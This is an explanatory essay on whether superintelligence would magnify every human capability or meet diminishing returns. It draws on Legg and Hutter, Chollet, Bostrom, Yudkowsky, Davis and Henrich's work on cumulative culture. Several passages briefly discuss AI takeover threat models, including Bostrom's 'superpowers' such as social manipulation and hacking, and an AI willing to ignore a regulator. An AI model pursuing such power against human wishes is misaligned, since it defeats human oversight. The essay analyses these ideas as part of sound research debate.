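# Superintelligence and human capabilities: the case for magnification and the case for diminishing returns

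## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" and called it the last invention that humanity would need to make. Some people argue that intelligence produced everything civilisation has, so an intelligence greater than ours would magnify everything people can do. Others argue that extra intelligence adds less and less, because performance on many tasks has an upper limit and most work also needs data, experiments, materials, time and other people's consent.

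Progress in AI has made the dispute more pressing. In 2026 the economist Noah Smith noted on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, yet productivity growth was only decent and most people's working lives had hardly changed. Some commentators blame bottlenecks, which are shortages of inputs other than intelligence that limit the overall result. Others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The two explanations are easy to confuse, partly because "intelligence" and "returns" each have several meanings.

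### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled a range of earlier definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score is the sum of its weighted rewards over all environments.

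*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

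The question in dispute depends on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter's score is a weighted sum of success, so a higher score means more achievement by definition, and the only open question is whether the extra success is on tasks that anyone cares about. Under Chollet's definition, a mediocre learner with enormous amounts of data can outperform a brilliant learner with little, so whether more intelligence leads to more achievement is an empirical question.

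Neither definition yields a simple scale like height. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number, but the number depends on how one weights the environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the preference for simplicity that sets their weights. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Chollet's measure needs a judgement about how much skill at each task is worth, which he calls a "subjective frame of reference". IQ doesn't provide such a scale either, because a score only ranks a person within a population. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning.

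Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the problem is general. Anyone can list kinds of task, weight them and compute a total, but someone else can always choose different weights that are about as plausible and get a very different ranking. For example, people can disagree about whether the ability to pick out objects in a cluttered room should count, and how much weight it should get relative to verbal puzzles. The problem is acute for current AI systems, which combine superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few people would make.

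Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, accept these complications in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity and that gains in intelligence may not always translate into gains in power. They deny only that this imposes a limit anywhere near the human level. They point out that chimpanzees and humans do not fall on a single scale either, yet the gap between them is plain.

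If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so "superintelligence" can have a clear meaning without a scale. But a phrase like "twice as intelligent" needs a unit of measurement, and so does any argument that depends on it.

### Better, faster and more numerous minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system can outdo people. It can think better thoughts, think the same thoughts faster, or consist of many minds working together. Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), adds that each task has its own performance curve for each kind of improvement. A person thinking ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one.

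An old puzzle shows the difference between better thinking and faster thinking. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to add up its ever shorter trips, 12 miles and then 2.4 and so on, as an infinite series. An easier way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* retells the story that the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once and, when the questioner supposed he had spotted the trick, said he had summed the series. If the story is true, he calculated so fast that he didn't need the trick. Ten slower people would have gained nothing by dividing the problem among themselves.

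An objection to one of these advantages may therefore not apply to the other two. Chollet conjectured in 2026 that intelligence has an optimum and that clever people are not far from it. Smith replies that AI could transform the economy even if this were right, because a firm can add artificial workers by building data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. The distinction also weakens an argument on the optimists' side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dismissed the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), arguing that a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up work on hundreds of problems. Much of that example's force comes from the size of the group, so it is weaker evidence about minds better than any human one.

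In practice the three advantages compete for the same resources. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an openly speculative estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms, might allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and thinking noticeably better.

### Two curves

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that each added unit of computing produces less additional intelligence, or that, with everything else held the same, each added unit of intelligence produces less additional achievement. From here on, "returns to intelligence" is used in the second sense.

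Diminishing returns can describe how much intelligence extra resources produce, or how much value extra intelligence produces. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a claim about each. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying resources by a fixed factor, such as ten, so returns diminish steeply. But he also held that the social and economic value of each equal gain grows faster than exponentially. The two claims are compatible. If every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and every unit multiplies value by ten, then value rises in proportion to resources. If each unit instead adds a fixed amount of value, every tenfold increase in resources adds only that same amount. Developers have measured the first relationship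 over many orders of magnitude, but those measurements don't establish the second. Altman offered no derivation for the second, and used it to argue that investment in AI should keep growing exponentially, a conclusion that is in OpenAI's interest.

The lack of a natural unit is a problem here too. Redwood Research compares two ways of measuring improvement within a profession of two million people. Someone five standard deviations above the median is about the best practitioner that two Earths would produce. Six standard deviations would take 500 Earths, and seven would take 400,000. The two steps are equal in standard deviations, but in rarity the first is a 250-fold improvement and the second an 800-fold one. If each step added the same amount of achievement, returns would be constant when measured in standard deviations and diminishing when measured by rarity. Measuring how much achievement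 a given quantity of computing produces removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether a disappointing result arose because computing added little intelligence or because intelligence added little achievement.

### Diminishing, capped and zero returns

Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. Evidence that returns are diminishing does not by itself show that they are about to run out. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2, but the total of gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number. It grows slowly, reaching only about 14.4 after a million steps.

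A ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed on a given task. Chollet's formal framework calls this "optimal skill" and treats it as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, and no player who has to guess before the coins settle can do better over the long run. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing one head wins only 18% of rounds and guessing two wins 81%. A player who notices the bias then does far better than one who doesn't, but once both have noticed it, more intelligence can't improve their results.

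Returns can also be zero from the start. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A more intelligent agent would understand more of the environment but receive the same reward. Everyday cases usually involve a bottleneck. As Second Thoughts observes, an assembly-line worker cannot work faster than the line moves. Unlike a ceiling, that limit disappears if somebody speeds up the line.

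The marginal return to intelligence, a term Amodei borrowed from economics, is what the next unit of intelligence would add. The average return is everything intelligence has achieved divided by all the intelligence applied. Suppose achievement grows as the square root of intelligence. At 100 units, the total is 10, an average of 0.1 per unit, but the next unit adds only about 0.05. At 10,000 units, the total is 100 and the next unit adds about 0.005. "Intelligence built civilisation" is a claim about the total, so it can be true even if the next unit adds very little, and it doesn't support any forecast about superintelligence without a further argument.

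### How the choice of measure decides the shape

Whether returns appear to diminish often depends on what one counts as achievement. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work through a case that matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right with probability p, errors strike independently, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times. The longest chain that the system finishes with probability s is therefore about

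n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to one half gives the second column below. The last two columns apply the same assumptions to jobs of fixed length.

| Accuracy per step | Longest chain finished half the time | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | 35% | practically never |
| 99% | about 69 steps | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | 99% | 37% |
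| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | 99.9% | 90% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points, a tenth of what the previous improvement added, but it also makes the chain ten times as long. Returns diminish quickly for someone whose jobs all take ten steps, and the improvement in the last row is barely worth paying for. If the jobs take a thousand steps, however, the first two rows are both useless and nearly all the value comes from the last two.

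Real systems can do worse or better than these assumptions predict. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Without intermediate reasoning, however, even the best model's success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% accuracy per step would have kept it above 50% for about 69. Accuracy per step fell over the run, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A worker who checks results and corrects mistakes can also last far longer than the formula predicts.

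Skill can also compound through planning. Second Thoughts describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more than two layers of planning, and if each of five layers adds a factor of two, the project takes 32 times as long.

None of this shows that chain length is the correct measure. Sinha and colleagues favour it because employers often pay people for their time, so task length may track economic value better than test scores do. That is reasonable for much office work. But a job of 693 steps is not necessarily worth ten jobs of 69, and some of the most valuable things people do, such as making a correct diagnosis, may depend on one or two difficult judgements.

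### The strong claim and its weaker versions

In its strong form, the case for magnification is that superintelligence would greatly increase every capability. A single important task with a ceiling close to present human performance would refute this, and the coin game shows that such ceilings are at least possible. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claims that superintelligence might greatly increase most capabilities, greatly increase a few that matter more than the rest, or modestly increase all of them. Good's definition covered only intellectual activities, so anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about every human capability has to explain how better thinking would help people build bridges and treat patients.

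The case for diminishing returns also has weaker and stronger versions. The weaker claim, that each increase in intelligence adds less than the last, is compatible with enormous total gains. The stronger claim is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. This rules out such gains and requires evidence that ceilings or bottlenecks limit progress close to the current human level.

The claim also depends on whose capabilities are meant. Altman's essay is about what humanity could do with AI's help. He writes that in a decade, perhaps everyone will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what an AI could do for itself, possibly against human wishes. The same obstacle can limit one much more than the other. A regulator that takes years to approve a drug limits what a hospital can do with an AI's discovery, but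 it might not restrain an AI willing to ignore the regulator.

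## Why would greater intelligence magnify every human capability?

By 1956, people had used engines for more than a century to exceed the power of their own muscles. That year, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that machines could exceed the power of their brains by as much, and that engineers could start building such a machine at once.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good tried to estimate what such a machine would be worth. He cited a colleague's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machine could also make the human race redundant. He also said it would be the last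 invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The best-known wording of the argument dates from 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnified that intelligence, they wrote, but an end to war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, repeated this almost word for word, but left out war and called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". More than 8,000 people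 signed the letter, but it called for research on how to make AI beneficial, so their signatures are weak evidence that they all accepted this argument. In *LCFI Launch* (2016), a speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, Hawking added mastering fire, growing food and understanding the cosmos as examples of what human intelligence has produced.

Nick Bostrom relies more on a comparison between species. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), humans dominate because they have cleverer brains, while other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and human fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar comparison in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), writing that an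 ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every important human capability depends on intelligence.
2. A small difference in intelligence between humans and other apes produced a vast difference in power.
3. Human intelligence is not the highest possible.
4. Therefore, an intelligence well above the human level would greatly extend every human capability.

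The three premises are plausible in some form, but the conclusion follows only if intelligence is also what people are short of, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### One organ, many skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Power of Intelligence* that charisma, money and guns all come from intelligence. He wrote the 2007 essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, in answer to people who associate intelligence with exams and chess and object that success takes other things too. They talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain", he wrote, and humans had to invent money and guns. Humans used the same organ to tame fire, cultivate wheat, defeat smallpox and build aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky calls whatever it does in all these cases "one trick". He and Nate Soares make the same argument in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part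 of the online supplement to their 2025 book. By intelligence they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's power to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle.

That is a good answer to the view that intelligence is only book learning, but it doesn't show that a single faculty lies behind all these skills. The brain also controls breathing and balance, yet nobody expects a better physicist to have better balance. Similarly, chess programs can beat every human player without having any charm.

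François Chollet went further and denied that any intelligence is general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky objected that the real world is not a random draw from all possible ones. It is full of regularities, and some methods can learn many different regularities. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

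P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A specialist predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance does better on the early flips if the coin really has that bias. After a couple of hundred flips, the rule has nearly caught up, and it would have done just as well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, for which the specialist's predictions would have been very poor. People are more general still. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, they see the pattern and predict each flip, whereas Laplace's rule just settles on a one-in-three chance of heads.

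So one faculty can serve many purposes, but that doesn't show that greater intelligence would magnify every human capability. Generality determines how many kinds of task a mind can learn, and there may still be a limit to how well any mind can perform each one, as there is in Legg and Hutter's coin game.

Another way to guarantee the link between intelligence and capability is to define intelligence by capability. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine, which people define by what it does rather than by what is inside it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they say that they attach the label to the capabilities. As with Legg and Hutter's score, more intelligence then means more capability by definition, so the premise no longer predicts anything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects in *The mistake of conflating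 intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence just means being good at getting what one wants in many areas of life, then nobody has ever been more intelligent than Stalin.

*Superintelligence 8* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. One could lead to another. An AI that was very good at AI research might use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. Reasoning could then lead to charm, provided the AI could learn what works on people.

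The list is much narrower than "every human capability", though, and leaves out nursing, bringing up children and playing the violin. Bostrom picked skills that would help an AI take control of the world, and he counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

### Two points and many curves

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that over the last thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. If a modest difference between human and chimpanzee brains produced that gap in ability, a further increase in intelligence beyond the human level might produce another gap as large.

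In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes this inference. He points out that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did afterward, and that this earlier growth brought no such power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but its plans pose little threat to mice.

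Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. Good noticed this in 1965, when he reported an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Davis adds that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across species. If so, nobody can say how small the step from chimpanzee to human was, or support the claim that its huge effect had a small cause.

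Even with a perfect measure, comparing chimpanzees with humans would not show how capable a more intelligent being would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chimpanzees have an intelligence of 1 and a capability of 1, and that humans have an intelligence of 2 and a capability of 1,000. Many curves pass through both points, and they give very different capabilities for an intelligence of 3.

| Shape of the curve | Capability at an intelligence of 3 |
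|---|---|
| A jump at some threshold, then level | 1,000 |
| Straight line | 1,999 |
| Power law (capability proportional to a fixed power of intelligence) | about 57,000 |
| Exponential (each unit multiplies capability by 1,000) | 1,000,000 |

Adding other animals to the curve helps a little. As Davis observes, if mice, dogs and chimpanzees all have negligible power to reshape the world, the curve is almost flat for a long way and then rises steeply. This refutes the idea that power grows in proportion to brains. But it counts even more strongly against the view that returns to intelligence always diminish, because they must have risen steeply somewhere between chimpanzees and modern humans. We cannot tell from these data whether the steep rise continues.

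The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues for a threshold. Its author, who admits to being no expert, objects that the usual comparison has a sample size of one and looks for others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet they don't dominate these animals and are sometimes killed by them. The cleverest animals in a region don't generally control it either. This looks more like a single divide with humans alone on one side than a sliding scale on which the smarter species wins. The author leaves open whether there is another such divide above us.

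The timing of human gains also weakens the comparison. A reader of the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the great gains came in the last few thousand years with no matching change in innate intelligence. That would make accumulated culture the more direct cause. Chapman probably understates what early humans could do, since, as a participant in Grace's reading group remarked, Stone Age humans spread across the whole planet, which chimpanzees never came close to doing. But those humans already had brains like ours and produced nothing like Nobel Prize-winning science.

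In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply to the review, Rob Bensinger argues that the advantages Bostrom expects an AI to have, such as enormous speed, have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains. He therefore sees no special reason to expect the gap between AI and humans to resemble the one between elephants and mice. This is a fair answer to the elephant example, but if differences between animals are a poor guide to AI, then so is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is the most vivid evidence for the argument.

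### Room above the human level

The premise that human intelligence is not the maximum has the best support of the three. Hawking and his co-authors point out that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they perform more advanced computations than a human brain. Bostrom likewise writes, in a short 2009 essay with the same title as his later book, *Superintelligence*, that human brain power is not a constant of nature like the speed of light. According to figures the MIRI reply quotes from Bostrom, light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

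The lack of anything more intelligent than humans in nature is weak evidence against this. Yudkowsky notes that evolution never produced animals with steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars.

Differences among people support the same conclusion. Human brains are made of the same materials and differ little in size or energy use, yet a few people can work out things that almost nobody else can. The MIRI reply argues that if "a single generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein", deliberate design should be able to do much better. It would be a strange coincidence if the most gifted people alive were at the physical limit of intelligence.

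It is less clear how far this goes. Davis warns that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes everyone shares, so they can't tell how hard it would be to add more of whatever set him apart. Einstein was also exceptional at physics, and a wide range of ability in physics isn't evidence of an equally wide range in bedside care or carpentry. There are data on a separate question, how much more the most able people achieve.

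Speed is the easiest advantage to imagine. Davis discounts it because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things, given ten times as long. Bensinger thinks saving time is enough of an advantage, since scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that thinking time produces progress at a fixed rate, as if nothing else took any time. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that this assumption can fail. If a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may matter more than how fast anyone thinks.

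Hawking and his co-authors claim too much when they write that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". Their argument about arranging particles concerns only what a machine can compute, not how much it could get done. For example, it still couldn't send a message faster than light, however much computation it had.

### What people are short of

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "intelligence made everything" to "more intelligence would make more of everything". Oxygen was as necessary as intelligence to every invention, symphony and cathedral in history, but doubling the supply of oxygen would not double the number of symphonies. People already have as much oxygen as they can use, and something else limits what they produce.

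Hawking and his co-authors describe the average return to intelligence, but a forecast about superintelligence depends on the marginal return. Finding out whether an input is scarce requires adding some of it while everything else stays the same and seeing whether output rises.

Good's megakeynes shows how easily the two get confused. Keynes may well have been worth £100 billion, but a second Keynes advising the same government would surely have been worth less, especially if the main difficulty was getting ministers to act on the advice. Good multiplied the figure by a million without saying what the additional Keyneses would do. He might have replied that an ultraintelligent machine would do things no number of economists could, and that its real value lay in helping humanity to survive. That may be so, but then the value of one economist is no guide to the value of the machine.

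Bostrom is one of the few defenders to state the missing premise. In his 2009 essay, he observes that all inventions, ideas and theories have passed through the human intellect, and adds, "Arguably, human brain power is the chief rate-limiting factor" in civilisation's development. A rate-limiting factor is the slowest step in a process, which sets the pace for the whole. If he is right, the argument is much stronger, because relieving the worst shortage helps most.

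The essay contains little direct evidence that greater intelligence would magnify every human capability. It lists many ways people already try to get more brain power, such as schooling, better infant nutrition, notepads and spreadsheets, scientific journals, and larger research communities. People keep paying for these things, which suggests that extra brain power is still worth having. But they also keep paying for laboratories, power stations and roads, so their spending doesn't suggest that brain power is the main thing missing.

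The main constraint also varies by kind of work. A mathematician with pencil and paper may lack only ideas, but a physicist with twenty good theories and no accelerator to test them would gain little from another theory.

Even if Bostrom is right that intelligence is the scarcest resource today, it would stop being the scarcest once there was enough of it. If AI made excellent thinking abundant, civilisation would speed up until some other step became the slowest. From then on, more intelligence would help only as far as it relieved the new shortage. So the premise supports a large gain from the first increase in intelligence much better than it supports unlimited gains from every later one. The size of that first gain would depend on how much faster the next-slowest step is, and on whether greater intelligence could be used to get around it.

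### How much of "every" survives

Davis accuses Bostrom of treating great intelligence as virtual omnipotence. In the MIRI reply, Bensinger rejects that reading and points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in important ways. A chimpanzee can outclimb any human, but this has not offset the human advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. Their argument also doesn't require an AI to improve in every capability, only to make large gains in the areas that matter most.

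This weaker claim is far more plausible. Ashby's engines are a good precedent. They multiplied the weight people could lift and the distance they could travel, and they transformed the world even though they did next to nothing for a violinist's bowing arm. But the weaker claim is harder to defend. Someone who believes that intelligence magnifies enough things has to say which ones and show that better thinking is what people lack in each, whereas someone who believes it magnifies everything can argue from what intelligence is.

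Defenders also reply that nobody can draw up the list of capabilities in advance. Yudkowsky imagines an observer of the savannah five million years ago. The ancestors of humans had no claws, armour or venom, their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies produced far too little heat to melt metal. The observer would have dismissed steel as absurd and the manipulation of DNA as even more absurd. Yudkowsky thinks a promise to reach Mars, unify physics and cure cancer and ageing sounds wrong today for the same reason. In his view, people can imagine working on each of these goals, but not a single trick that would achieve them all.

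He gives a more careful version in the reply to Chollet. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody yet knew. Some of a superintelligence's solutions might be opaque to people in the same way.

The savannah story is right that humans became powerful by taking up smelting, farming and writing, which no ape had done, rather than by getting a little better at what apes already did. Even if many of today's tasks are close to a ceiling, a survey of them could therefore miss most of what a superintelligence would be good for.

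The air conditioner example is less helpful, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people today but lacked five centuries of physics. The MIRI reply has a similar example, in which a traveller goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want and rises to great wealth and power. That traveller could be a person of ordinary intelligence. Both examples show how much knowledge can magnify what people do. They are evidence about intelligence only if a greater mind would gather the knowledge much faster, and that assumption makes the particle accelerator example relevant again.

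The limits of our imagination can also lead us to either underestimate or overestimate what is possible. Yudkowsky is right that our ignorance of how to do something doesn't make it impossible, but we can't assume that a way to do it exists. The person in 1517 who couldn't understand an air conditioner might have thought that a perpetual-motion machine, which is physically impossible, was a promising idea.

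## Was civilisation built by intelligence or by accumulated culture?

Each generation learns most of what it knows from earlier ones, adds a little and passes on the total. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, and it produces things that no one person could invent from nothing, such as canoes and vaccines. The case for magnification starts from the premise that intelligence produced everything civilisation has. If civilisation owes more to inherited knowledge and techniques than to the cleverness of the people who use them, a cleverer mind might add less than that premise suggests.

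The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for accumulated culture in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In an article by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, he says that intelligence "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story".

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Henrich devotes an early chapter to lost European explorers. One was Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find the north-west passage. Kay (2018) notes in his review of the book, also titled *The Secret of Our Success*, that the expedition had fuel, a well-stocked library and enough food for years. Ice trapped the expedition, and Franklin and 128 officers and crew died in conditions that other people had survived for thousands of years.

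Robert Burke, William Wills and John King crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. They could not fish or hunt, according to the slides of Henrich's 2016 lecture *The Secret of Our Success*. The Yandruwandha people, who lived well in the same place, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because he made contact with local people.

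In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) adds the case of Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant who led 27 men into the rainforest of Panama in 1854 against the advice of the local Cuna. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked. They fired guns to signal to each other, but the forest muffled the high-pitched shots. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry further. Strain's men poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts that dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

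These are stories about failures, so they are not a fair sample of expeditions, and the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* attributes Burke and Wills's fate partly to poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. But the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so the main difference between them was what they had learned. The stories are good evidence that inherited knowledge matters a great deal. They are much weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence, because no expedition included anyone far more intelligent than a human.

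Henrich also argues that people often benefit from techniques they don't understand. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin whose deficiency causes pellagra, but cooks told interviewers that the ash was just their "custom" and wasn't necessary. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. Richerson and Boyd (2020) point out in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that careless preparation can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped the tedious leaching and toasting would notice nothing wrong for a long time, so people did better by trusting tradition than by trusting their own judgement.

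Culture can therefore solve problems without anyone working out the answer, but it does so slowly, and the people who get it wrong along the way are harmed. Understanding the problem is often a faster way to reach a good technique. A chemist who knows about cyanide, for example, can test a batch of manioc in an afternoon.

### The dispute over Tasmania

If culture is a shared store, small and isolated groups might lose part of it. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. He wrote that Tasmanians lost valuable technologies over about 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs.

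His explanation is a simple model. The most skilled person in one generation has skill z, and N learners try to copy that person. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how much. With enough learners, one of them may match or surpass the original by luck or talent, and the next generation copies that person instead. For the probability distribution Henrich chose, the best learner's average skill is

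z − α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

Skill holds steady if the last two terms cancel, which requires a population of e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, about 83 learners are enough. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, about 616 are needed. A group that shrinks below the critical size loses a little skill each generation, even if its members are no less intelligent.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They write that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. The model also depends on everyone copying the best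 person available. In most small societies studied, children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where learners copy only a parent, the link between population and skill disappears. A group that loses its best teachers can also practise more to compensate.

Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. One, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), covered 45 groups of small-scale farmers and herders and found the relationship even after allowing for risk. Henrich's side replied that the critics had ignored evidence from languages and innovation rates.

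Experimental results are also mixed. In several laboratory studies, people who could copy more teachers built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay and colleagues, 2019), participants made paper planes, which flew further over the generations only if each person saw one predecessor's plane. People who saw two or four made no progress, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

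Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a group's size determines how much culture it can keep. Henrich's broader case does not depend on Tasmania, because the hunger of Strain's men supports it whatever happened to the bone points.

### What toddlers can do that apes can't

A more direct test is to compare apes with young children, who have had little time to absorb culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, judging quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding gestures and working out what someone was trying to do.

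The children should have led by a similar margin on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans specialise in learning from each other.

| Correct trials | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
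| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

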